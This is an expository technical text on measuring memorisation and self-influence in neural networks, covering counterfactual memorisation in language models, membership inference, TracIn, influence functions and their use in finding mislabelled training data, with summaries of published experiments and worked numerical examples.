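A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, so each token is in effect the label for the text before it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapt Feldman's definition by replacing "predicts the label" with per-token accuracy, the share of a document's tokens that the model guesses right when it sees the true text before each one. A document's counterfactual memorisation is its average per-token accuracy under models trained on it, minus the average under models trained without it. Usynin and colleagues write the definition for any measure of performance, so it also covers models that generate data without labels.

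Zhang and colleagues used about two million documents each from news sites, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of its documents. Every document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and not in that of the other 300 or so.

In all three collections, the models were 16 to 17 percentage points more accurate on their own training documents than on new ones, so the average score was probably about 0.16 or 0.17. Among the news documents, a report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, a story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, and a stock-options notice made from a template scored 0.04. The models learned most of the notice's text from others made from the same template, so leaving it out made little difference.

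In this data, documents of intermediate difficulty scored highest. Easy documents scored low because the models could predict them even without training on them. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even models trained on them predicted them poorly.

These scores would probably be lower for a language model trained in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data, whereas developers often train large language models on each document only once. The study found that memorisation grew steadily with the number of passes.

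Long training also exposes a weakness in the comparison. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue that counterfactual scores indicate memorisation too early. They calculate the score by subtracting the loss of the model trained with a text from the loss of the model trained without it, at the same point in training, and dividing by the latter. Early on, the model trained on the text has the lower loss, but the other model is still learning the language and might soon do as well. Ghosh and colleagues instead compare the model trained on the text with the lowest loss that the model without it ever reaches. They prove that this stricter score is never higher than the counterfactual one.

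The same objection applies late in training. Zhang and colleagues' models began to get worse at new documents after about five passes, so by the sixtieth pass some of the difference between the two groups probably came from the decline of the models trained without the document. Under the stricter score, that part would not count as memorisation.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their measure on 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, using strings from artificial languages with known grammars. For a few strings, they trained Mistral-7B with and without the string. Doing this for every string would have taken too much compute, so elsewhere they used an unseen string of the same frequency instead of retraining. This works when equally frequent strings are equally easy to learn, which they found to be roughly true of their artificial languages. The assumption is riskier for ordinary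 text.

### Estimates for larger models

Training hundreds of copies of a model with billions of parameters is rarely practical, so recent work looks for less compute-intensive substitutes for the model trained without the text. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models can be enough. One trains on a random half of the texts and the other on the remaining half, so each text is in the training data of exactly one. Averaged over many splits and runs, the difference between the probabilities the two models give a text equals the effect of training on it. For any one text, however, a single pair gives a very noisy estimate.

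Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used a similar design for pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. They trained some models on an English collection and others on the same collection with book passages, biographies and test questions added. Because they chose the insertions at random, a difference in how the models perform on the inserted texts as a group is good evidence of memorisation. They found that models memorise the inserted texts less when the collection is larger, and that models can forget texts that appear only early in training.

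*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes an earlier method that needs only one training run. It compares the change in a model's performance on texts it has just trained on with the change over the same period on texts it has not reached yet. In Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The method gives averages for groups of texts, so it cannot rank individual documents.

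In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) instead measure whether a model reproduces its training text exactly. They fine-tune (further train) a pretrained model on a million short texts, then prompt it with the first 50 tokens of each. A text counts as memorised if the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly and could not do so before fine-tuning. With Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorised texts grew as the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. This means the share was roughly 4 to 16 times higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

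Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning does not measure self-influence, because the model before fine-tuning has not seen the other 999,999 fine-tuning texts either. If a hundred emails follow one template, the fine-tuned model may reproduce each of them because it saw the others. All of them then count as memorised, even though removing any one would change little. Borkar and colleagues suggest that repeated and templated text explains much of the memorisation they found in emails and conversations.

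### Inferring who was in the training set

A high memorisation score also means that an outsider may be able to tell whether the example was in the training data. Somebody with access to one of the 2,000 classifiers could guess that it trained on the sphynx photograph if it labels the photograph a cat. They would guess this correctly for 95% of the classifiers that trained on the photograph, and wrongly for 30% of those that did not. The difference, 0.65, is the memorisation score.

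Researchers call this kind of guess membership inference. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, prove in general that the best guesser's advantage, meaning the rate of correct yeses minus the rate of false ones, is at least as large as the memorisation score. In their experiments with image classifiers, membership was much easier to infer for highly memorised examples than for examples that were merely unlike the rest of the data.

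An example with a score of 0 may still be exposed, because outsiders can often see the classifier's confidence as well as its top answer. If training on the ordinary tabby reliably raises confidence in "cat" from 96% to 97%, that difference gives some evidence of whether the tabby was in the training set, even though the top answer never changes.

For language models trained in the usual way, the leak seems modest on average. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same subset design, but trained each model on a random 50% of a fixed pool of web documents instead of 70%. They scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random document outside the training set, so guessing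 scores 50%. When models made a single pass over an amount of text matched to their size, the attacks scored below 70%. Making two passes over half as much text raised the score for one model from 62% to 74%, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeated passes increase memorisation.

Larger models leaked more when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed, but not when the amount of text grew with the model. In the second case, the figure was 70% at 85 million parameters and 55% at 1 billion. A claim that larger models memorise more therefore needs to specify how much data they trained on.

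They also checked whether a model would reproduce the exposed documents. Of the 1,000 documents their attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Yet the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Training on a document can therefore change a model enough for an attack to detect that the document was used, without making the model likely to reproduce it.

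## Estimating self-influence from gradients

Most people who want to rank their training examples have one trained model and can't train thousands more, but they can still estimate self-influence from gradients. TracIn sums the squared norm of an example's gradient at several points during training, weighted by the learning rate, while the influence function uses only the gradient and curvature at the end of training.

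### TracIn

Suppose a training program uses one photograph per step. Each time it uses the sphynx, it moves the parameters by −η*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the sphynx and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Garima and colleagues define the sphynx's influence on any photograph as the total drop in that photograph's loss over the steps that used the sphynx. The influences of all the training examples on a photograph add up to the total drop in its loss over training.

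For the diagonal, we need the drop in the sphynx's own loss. If the step is small, moving the parameters by −η*g* lowers the loss by about η‖*g*‖², where ‖*g*‖² is the squared length of the gradient, the sum of the squares of its entries. Nobody saves the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses *k* checkpoints and assumes that training visited the example once before each:

self-influence ≈ η₁‖*g*₁‖² + η₂‖*g*₂‖² + … + η*ₖ*‖*gₖ*‖².

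To compute the score for one example:

1. Load a checkpoint and compute the gradient of the loss on the example, using its recorded label.
2. Square the entries of the gradient and add them up.
3. Multiply by the learning rate in use at that point of training.
4. Do the same for the other checkpoints and add the results.

The gradient has a simple form in the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies these by its weights to get a score for each class. The error vector is the predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label has a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for each of the others. The squared length of the last layer's gradient is the squared length of the error vector times the squared length of the features.

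Here are invented figures for three photographs, using only the last layer. The learning rate is always 0.1 and the squared length of the features is always 10, so each entry is the squared length of the error vector.

| Photograph and label | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Final checkpoint | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tabby, "cat" | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| Sphynx, "cat" | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.017 | 1.42 |
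| Tabby, "chair" | 1.26 | 1.46 | 0.017 | 2.74 |

The error on the mislabelled tabby grows at first, because the classifier becomes surer that the animal is a cat, and shrinks later as the classifier fits the label "chair". An untrained classifier that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 on every photograph. The mislabelled tabby's loss ends at 0.11, a drop of 0.99. If the training steps on this photograph lowered its loss by 2.74, steps on other photographs must have raised it by 1.75, presumably because many of them were correctly labelled tabbies.

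The ordinary tabby scores 0.27, although leaving it out of training would raise its loss by only 0.01. TracIn counts the effect of the training steps taken on a photograph, even if other photographs would have taught the classifier the same thing. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contains near-duplicates, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter. It is a drawback for somebody looking for memorised examples, since every example gets some score from the early checkpoints, when the classifier is wrong about nearly everything.

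The approximations seem to lose little accuracy as long as the checkpoints are well chosen. In a network with 240,000 parameters trained on MNIST, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version of TracIn than the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss was flat and the gradients were small. On CIFAR-10, different checkpoints found different mislabelled images. The ranking from epoch 30 found more of the deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 found more of the trucks. Weighting all the checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate.

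### Influence functions without the full Hessian

The influence function's estimate is *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*/*n*, as in linear regression. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian *H* has a trillion entries, so it is far too large to invert and usually too large to store. But software can multiply *H* by a vector without forming the full matrix, and the two common methods rely on this.

The older method is stochastic estimation, usually with LiSSA. This algorithm starts with *x* = *g* and repeatedly replaces *x* with *g* + *x* − *Hx*, using a fresh random batch of training examples to compute *Hx* each time. If *x* stops changing, then *Hx* = *g*, so *x* = *H*⁻¹*g*. Taking the dot product of *x* and *g* and dividing by *n* gives the self-influence.

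In a single direction with a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the successive values of *x* are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct answer of 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but *x* is only 10.5 after ten updates. Stopping early therefore underestimates the contribution of nearly flat directions, much as damping does. If the curvature is above 2, *x* diverges, so users first scale the Hessian down.

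This method is inefficient for self-influence because it requires a separate calculation of *H*⁻¹*g* for each training example. By contrast, to find which training examples influenced one test photograph, we can compute *H*⁻¹*g* once for that photograph and reuse it for every training example.

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, avoid this repetition with a method called Arnoldi iteration:

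1. Start from a random vector and multiply it by *H* about 200 times in a row, each time removing whatever the new vector shares with the earlier ones.
2. Use the overlaps recorded along the way, a table of about 200 by 200, to find the directions in which the loss curves most and the curvature λ in each.
3. Keep the *R* most strongly curved directions, typically between 10 and 100.
4. For each training example, find the component *c* of its gradient along each of these directions.

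The estimate is then

self-influence ≈ (*c*₁²/λ₁ + *c*₂²/λ₂ + … + *c*ᵣ²/λᵣ) / *n*, with *r* = *R*.

Only the last step depends on the example. For a network with 800,000 parameters, the first three steps took 353 seconds, and scoring a set of digits along 10 directions then took 0.2 seconds. LiSSA took 4,900 seconds to score the same set with ten updates per example. Schioppa and colleagues also applied their method to networks with up to 300 million parameters.

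Arnoldi gains its speed by discarding the directions with the least curvature, but these are the directions that dividing by λ weights most heavily. Schioppa and colleagues defend this by arguing that noise in the estimated Hessian does the most damage in these directions, because the variance of the result grows as 1/λ². They also trained a network with only 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Given enough directions, Arnoldi found wrong labels better than the exact Hessian did, which they attribute to curvatures close to zero in the exact Hessian.

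### When the model fits everything

At the final checkpoint in the table above, the sphynx and the mislabelled tabby have the same score, 0.017. The classifier gives both recorded labels a probability of 90%, so the errors are equally small and don't show how hard each label was to learn. A larger network might give every recorded label a probability of 99.99%. All the gradients would then be close to zero, and tiny differences between them would decide the ranking.

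Linear regression has the same difficulty when it has enough parameters to fit any set of recorded values. Every residual is then 0 and every leverage is 1, so the exact formula *e*/(1 − *h*) becomes 0/0. The model might predict an example badly if it had not trained on it, but we can no longer tell this from the residual and the leverage.

The curvature also disappears in many directions. *GEX* (Kim, Kim and Yang) proves that if a network with *P* parameters fits *N* examples perfectly under squared error, with *K* outputs for each example, the loss is exactly flat in at least *P* − *NK* directions. With 10,000 photographs, three classes and a million parameters, at least 970,000 directions are flat, so the Hessian has no inverse. Each training example's gradient is also zero along those directions, so they contribute nothing to the score once we add damping. But in nearly flat directions,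 a small gradient divided by a very small curvature can dominate the score.

Damping replaces each curvature λ with λ + α. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Example A has a gradient of 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, and example B has a gradient of 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With α = 0.001, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.91 (leaving out the division by *n*). With α = 1, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.01, so the order reverses. If Arnoldi keeps only the first direction, B scores 0.

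When α is much larger than all the curvatures, the score approaches ‖*g*‖²/α, which gives the same ranking as TracIn with one checkpoint. The damping α therefore determines where the score falls between the influence function and the plain gradient norm. This helps explain K and Søgaard's finding that small changes in damping alter the scores a lot.

The length of training also affects the score. Schioppa and colleagues gave 20% of a set of MNIST digits random labels, trained the 800,000-parameter network on them, and ranked the digits by self-influence. They measured the rankings with average precision, which is 1 if all the wrong labels come first and about equal to the share of wrong labels if the order is random. They then repeated the experiment with ten times as much training.

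| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 100 passes, with a penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 updates | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The digits and the share of wrong labels were the same in all three columns. Without the penalty, 100 passes made the network overfit, and the methods that use only the final model lost more than half of their average precision. TracIn with ten checkpoints lost less, probably because the network's errors were still large at the earlier checkpoints. The penalty restored most of the lost precision, probably by stopping the network from fitting the wrong labels completely. A poor ranking can therefore reflect the training schedule more than the data.

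### What the influence function of a network approximates

If a network breaks the assumptions behind the influence function, the formula must be estimating something other than the effect of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what that is. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained parameters and look for new ones that make the following total as small as possible:

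(average change in the network's predictions on the training set) − (loss on the chosen example)/*n* + (α/2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters).

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions, using a measure of distance called a Bregman divergence. The middle term rewards the network for getting the chosen example wrong, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. The factor α is the damping.

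The diagonal score then measures how much the loss on a photograph rises when we push the network to forget it while holding the rest of the network nearly in place. Retraining measures the loss on the photograph for a network that never trained on it. The two results can differ a lot, because the trained parameters already contain what the network learned from the photograph, and the penalties discourage large changes to those parameters.

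Bae and colleagues split the gap between the influence function and retraining into five parts. The network starts from trained instead of random parameters, damping holds it close to them, and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. These three account for most of the gap. The other two are approximation errors, from treating the response as linear and from solving for *H*⁻¹*g* inexactly, and they were much smaller. For ResNet-20, a small image network, trained on MNIST, the first three each changed the network's outputs by a distance of between 4 and 5, and the last two by 0.002 or less.

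They also removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated and actual changes in test loss for five networks. The estimates' rank correlation with the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, which is no better than chance. Their rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response function was between 0.52 and 0.99. The sample is small, and the evidence about self-influence is only indirect because the experiment measured effects on test photographs.

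In another experiment, Bae and colleagues did use the diagonal. They took a tenth of MNIST, gave 10% of the images random labels, and ranked all the images by self-influence under the proximal Bregman response function. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with the 20% expected from a random order. The influence function did about as well. So self-influence can be useful for checking labels even when it is a poor estimate of the effect of retraining without an example. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if a person's photograph had never been in the training set, because that requires an accurate estimate of that effect.

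### Error and leverage again

In linear regression, the influence function gives *e*²*h*, the squared residual times the leverage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that gradient-based scores for networks have the same structure. To a first approximation, the influence of example *i* on example *j* is a product:

(error signal on *j*) × (similarity of *i* and *j*) × (error signal on *i*).

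An error signal measures how the loss changes as the model's output changes. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, it is the error vector from the TracIn example. The similarity measures how far a change in the parameters that moves the output on *i* also moves the output on *j*. (With several classes the error signals are vectors and the similarity is a small matrix.)

When an example is scored against itself, its error signal appears twice and the similarity measures how easily the model can change its output on that example. In the one-parameter regression, the error signal is −*e* and the similarity is the leverage, *x*² divided by the sum of *x*² over all the examples. TracIn and the influence function use the same error signals but different similarities. TracIn treats all parameter directions alike, while the influence function gives more weight to those in which the loss is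 nearly flat.

For a logistic regression on photographs of clothing, Li and colleagues ranked training examples by how one gradient step on each affects the loss on other photographs, and compared these rankings with those from the inverse Hessian. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.04. The similarity between different examples can be positive or negative. The two methods should agree better on self-influence, where both scores grow with the square of the same error.

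As in regression, we can't tell from the product alone whether an example scores high because of its error or because the model can easily adjust to it. But the residual is not reliable here, as it was in regression. The mislabelled point in the five-point example kept a large residual at the end of training, whereas a large network fits such a point, so its error is visible only at earlier checkpoints.

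Li and colleagues also tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, but they ranked training examples by how much each one harmed predictions on 5,000 photographs with trusted labels, so their detection figures do not apply to self-influence. One comparison still shows that similarity, like leverage, is a poor guide to wrong labels unless it is combined with the training example's error. With 20% of labels wrong, ranking by similarity alone gave a precision-recall score (close to average precision) of 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.20 for a random order. In a follow-up, adding the error signal to one of these similarity measures raised its score from 0.22 to 0.34.

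### Using only some of the layers

Computing gradients for every parameter of a large network takes a lot of time and memory, so people often use only the last layer. Results from the last layer alone seem to conflict. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, they missed nearly all of the memorised examples in CIFAR-100. But Garima and colleagues used only last-layer gradients on CIFAR-10 and found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of the TracIn ranking.

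Both results make sense once we distinguish where a network stores a label from where its error is visible. Suppose a photograph of a tabby is mislabelled as a chair. If the frozen layers have learned to give it features like those of real chairs, any last layer that recognises chairs will call the tabby a chair, even if that layer wasn't trained on the photograph.

Last-layer TracIn instead measures the network's error on the label at several points during training. The gradient of every layer depends on the same error vector, so the last layer reflects the error even if most of the memorisation happens elsewhere. Ranking examples also requires only that the scores be in the right order, while Feldman and Zhang counted how many scores exceeded 0.25, which depends on their actual values.

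The rest of Garima and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. They changed 10% of the labels, giving each affected photograph the wrong class that a model trained on correct labels had rated most likely. The network fitted 99.6% of the resulting training labels. A last-layer influence function used the same layer as TracIn, but only from the end of training, when most of the error was gone. The top 20% of its ranking contained fewer than half of the wrong labels.

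The later layers alone are not always enough. Schioppa and colleagues trained a model to translate German into English, and tested how well Arnoldi could find sentence pairs whose translations they had shuffled. Average precision was 0.54 with all the layers and 0.29 with only the last three layers of the decoder, the part that generates the translation. For a pretrained image model that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using the top 10% of the parameters did slightly better than using all of them, 0.64 against 0.57. This may be because fine-tuning leaves the earlier layers mostly unchanged, so their gradients add more noise than information.

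Recent work on language models further complicates the choice of layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, fine-tuned four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on text classification tasks with noisy labels. They scored each training example by its influence on validation examples, removed the worst 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy. These scores measure influence on other examples rather than self-influence, but the test still shows which layers have useful gradients.

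With scores averaged over validation examples, the last layer was generally the weakest choice. Early and middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually did better in the larger models. With Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15% above the worst. For Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

They then combined the scores by voting instead of averaging, with each validation example's votes going to the training examples ranked as most harmful to it. TracIn on Mistral's last layer moved from 12th place among the configurations to joint first, so part of the last layer's weakness came from averaging, in which a few very large scores can outweigh the rest. Self-influence does not average over validation examples, so it avoids this problem, but summing squared gradients over several layers can let one layer dominate in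 a similar way.

### Are quadratic scores too blunt?

The self-influence scores from TracIn and the influence function are both quadratic in the gradient. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes them unable to separate wrong labels from right ones. At the end of training, the gradients average to zero over the training set. If their components also follow a normal distribution centred on zero, or another stable distribution, the distribution of a quadratic score has a single peak. Self-influence measured by retraining the model can have two peaks, a large one for ordinary examples and a small one further out for mislabelled examples. Kim and colleagues argue that a quadratic score merges these two groups into one peak.

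They propose a method that does not use gradients for the score itself. It rests on a fact about the influence function. If we shift the trained parameters at random, following a bell-shaped distribution whose spread is given by *H*⁻¹, and predict the change in an example's loss from its gradient, the average squared change is exactly *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*. Kim and colleagues replace the predicted change with the actual change, and the random shifts with further training:

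1. Start from the final model, continue training, and save several copies of the parameters along the way.
2. For each copy, compute the loss on the example and subtract its loss under the original model.
3. Square these differences and average them.

The first attempt kept the random shifts. On a toy dataset of two circles of points with a few unusual points in the middle, it gave the ordinary points higher scores than the unusual ones. The inverse Hessian makes the shifts largest in flat directions, where they hardly affect the predicted loss but can change the actual loss a lot.

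The new score, GEX, measures how unstable an example's loss is when training continues. It only loosely resembles self-influence, because the example stays in the training set throughout and squaring hides whether its loss rose or fell. It did very well at finding wrong labels, though. The table gives average precision with 10% of the labels corrupted.

| Dataset | Arnoldi | TracIn, with compressed gradients | GEX |
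|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet (vision transformer) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

On a version of CIFAR-10 with mistakes made by real annotators, GEX scored 0.95, TracIn 0.65 and Arnoldi 0.46.

The results are more convincing than the argument about peaks. Kim and colleagues support the bell curve with a normality test and take its near-zero p-values as confirmation, but low p-values ordinarily mean that the data is not bell-shaped. Their proof also covers other stable distributions, but it assumes that all the gradients come from one such distribution. This may not be true when small gradients from correct examples are mixed with large ones from mislabelled examples.

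Scores whose distribution has a single peak can also still produce a good ranking. If the mislabelled examples fill the far tail, a reviewer who starts from the highest score will find them all before reaching any correctly labelled ones. Schioppa and colleagues' quadratic scores reached average precisions of up to 0.99 on MNIST when training was short, so squaring the gradient cannot be the whole problem.

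One of Kim and colleagues' comparisons points to a better explanation. They kept the same extra copies of the model but predicted each change in loss from the gradient at the original parameters, and average precision on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.18. Near the end of training, the gradient is almost zero both for examples the network has just managed to fit and for those it fits easily. Continued training moves the parameters far enough for the actual losses on the two kinds of example to differ. If this explanation is right, GEX does well mainly because it recovers information that the final gradients no longer contain, and earlier checkpoints can also supply that information.

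### Gradient norms in language-model pretraining

A model that trains on each text only once takes one step on it, so the text's exact TracIn self-influence has a single term, η‖*g*‖² at the moment of that step. Adding terms from other checkpoints would count steps that never happened, although Garima and colleagues note that we can read the total as the influence the text would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint.

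Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, arrive at the same quantity from another direction. They measure how much each training text moves a model's parameters towards their final values. If one step moves the parameters by Δ, the squared distance to the final parameters falls by

2Δ · (final parameters − current parameters) − ‖Δ‖².

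The first term is large when the step points towards the final model. The second penalises the size of the step and contains η²‖*g*‖² for each text, which is the learning rate times the text's TracIn self-influence. A text with high self-influence therefore loses credit, which fits the observation that mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients.

Difficult text can be helpful despite the penalty. Nishida and colleagues applied their measure to 18 training runs of the Pythia models, sampling 1,000 texts from each interval between checkpoints. They judged difficulty by how badly a finished 12-billion-parameter model predicted each text. In the run of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the hardest fifth of the texts accounted for about 20% of the total contribution early in training and about 25% in the middle, after rescaling. The penalty shrinks with the square of the learning rate and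 the first term only in proportion to it, so when a large gradient points the right way, the first term can easily exceed the penalty.

The link to TracIn depends on training with plain gradient steps and on texts in a batch pushing the parameters in unrelated directions. Language models are usually trained with methods such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step using earlier gradients, so ranking texts by raw gradient norm can give a different order from ranking them by how far each one moved the model.

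## Finding wrong labels

Nobody knows which labels in an ordinary dataset are wrong, so researchers usually test self-influence on errors they add themselves. They change a share of the labels, train a model on the result, and rank the training examples from highest to lowest self-influence. Then they count how many of the changed labels a reviewer would find by checking the list from the top.

### How to score a ranking

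Suppose that 1,000 of our 10,000 photographs have wrong labels. A reviewer who checks 2,000 photographs in random order will find about 20% of the errors. With a perfect ranking, the reviewer would find every error in the first 1,000 checks. The recall curve plots the share of errors found against the share of examples checked, and the curves for most rankings fall between these two cases. A result such as "the top 20% contained 80% of the wrong labels" is one point on the curve. Here, the first 2,000 photographs would include 800 errors and 1,200 correct labels, so the precision, the share of checked examples with wrong labels, would be 40%.

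Average precision summarises the whole list in one number. It is the mean of the precisions measured each time the reviewer reaches a wrong label. If ten photographs include three wrong labels, in positions 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.72. A random order gives an average precision of roughly the share of wrong labels, so 0.3 is good if 3% of the labels are wrong but no better than chance if 30% are.

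Some papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. In the ten-photograph example, this happens in 17 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. A random order gives 0.5 on average, whatever the share of wrong labels. The AUC gives equal weight to every part of the list, whereas average precision depends mostly on the top, which is the only part a reviewer with limited time will see.

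### The founding tests

Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails (about 415) and trained a logistic regression on them to recognise spam from the words in each email. They then simulated a reviewer who checks emails one at a time and corrects any flipped label. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the errors sooner than starting with the highest training loss or checking at random. It also raised the model's accuracy on 1,035 other emails faster. Koh and Liang repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels, so the advantage over the loss was not luck, but the result comes from one dataset and one simple type of model.

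The formula suggests that the advantage came from leverage. For logistic regression, self-influence is roughly (1 − *p*)² times a version of leverage, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the recorded label. Suppose a flipped email contains several words that appear in hardly any other email. The model can attach weight to those words and raise *p* to 0.7, which leaves a loss of only 0.36. An ambiguous but correctly labelled email with *p* = 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, so a reviewer who goes by the loss checks it first. If the leverages are 0.5 for the flipped email and 0.05 for the ambiguous one, their self-influence scores are 0.045 and 0.008, which puts the flipped email first. Leverage also raises the scores of correct emails with rare words, so it could have made the ranking worse, but it helped on this set of emails.

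Garima and colleagues ran the other founding test, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 network. The wrong labels lowered the network's accuracy on new photographs from 93.4% to 87.0%. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels. The top 20% by influence function contained fewer than half, as did the top 20% by representer points, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from individual training examples. Correcting the wrong labels found in the same portion of each ranking improved accuracy more with TracIn than with the other two methods.

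Using plausible wrong classes makes the test harder and more realistic than changing labels at random. A truck labelled "car" gets some support from real cars, while a truck labelled "frog" gets almost none.

### Newer networks

Results on larger problems have been much weaker. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* compares a simplified TracIn, which uses only the trained model, with TRAK, which approximates the curvature from randomly compressed gradients. The test uses 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels corrupted. The paper's own method learns a weight for each layer from 1,000 other photographs, without examples of wrong labels. The table shows the AUC for ResNet-18, a small image network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

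| Network | Method | All layers equal | Learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.80 | 0.83 |

On ResNet-18, plain TracIn did little better than chance. Changing the network raised the AUC by 0.17 for TracIn and 0.20 for TRAK, more than any change of method or weights did on a given network. A result from someone else's model therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether self-influence will find errors in your own data.

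Two features of the experiment probably made the wrong labels hard to find. The simplified TracIn takes its gradients at the end of training, when the network may already have fitted the wrong labels. The 50,000 photographs were also spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which left only about 50 per class. A network trained on so few examples of each class often fails on new photographs, so its predictions for many correctly labelled photographs also depend on having trained on them. If most examples have high self-influence, the wrong labels don't stand out.

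George and colleagues compared error detectors on text and tables, and found that detectors found errors better when their underlying model predicted well. This is consistent with how self-influence works. It picks out examples that the rest of the data fails to support, and a model that has learned little from that data will identify them poorly.

### Does it beat cheaper signals?

Computing the loss on an example takes one pass through the model, with no gradients or curvature. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than the size of the loss, but they did not test whether it finds more errors. Koh and Liang tested this on the spam emails, but they used only the loss at the end of training. Other signals that need little compute track the whole of training.

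One signal is the margin, which is the model's raw score for the recorded class minus its highest score for any other class. Area under the margin adds up the margins over training and flags the examples with the lowest totals as possibly mislabelled. The table shows these signals for the three photographs from the TracIn example, using invented probabilities that match the earlier error figures. The averages are over the three checkpoints.

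| Photograph and label | Final loss | Average loss | Average margin | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tabby, "cat" | 0.03 | 0.21 | 2.75 | 0.27 |
| Sphynx, "cat" | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.42 |
| Tabby, "chair" | 0.11 | 1.44 | −0.41 | 2.74 |

The final loss can't separate the sphynx from the mislabelled tabby. The average loss, the average margin and TracIn rank the three photographs in the same order.

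This agreement is expected if all photographs have features of similar length, because last-layer TracIn then ranks them only by how large the error was during training, and the loss and the margin measure much the same thing. George and colleagues' survey lists the length of the error vector as a separate detector.

TracIn may have beaten the influence function on CIFAR-10 because it used gradients from many checkpoints, or simply because it used many checkpoints. Garima and colleagues compared it with two other attribution methods but not with the average loss, so their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

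Another signal is disagreement between models. We train several models on different random parts of the data and check how often the models that did not train on an example predict its recorded label. This frequency is the "without" half of Feldman's memorisation score, and it determines the whole score if the models fit all their training labels. In that case, disagreement measures self-influence by retraining, with no need for gradients. Ten or twenty models may be enough if the aim is only to put likely errors near the top of the ranking.

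George and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training about three million models to test ten detectors on ten text datasets and nine tabular ones. The detectors included the influence function's self-influence, TracIn, the training loss, the area under the margin and two measures of disagreement. In one test they relabelled the 10% of training examples that each detector rated most likely to be mislabelled, then measured a new model's loss on test data. On most datasets the loss was lower than after relabelling a random 10%.

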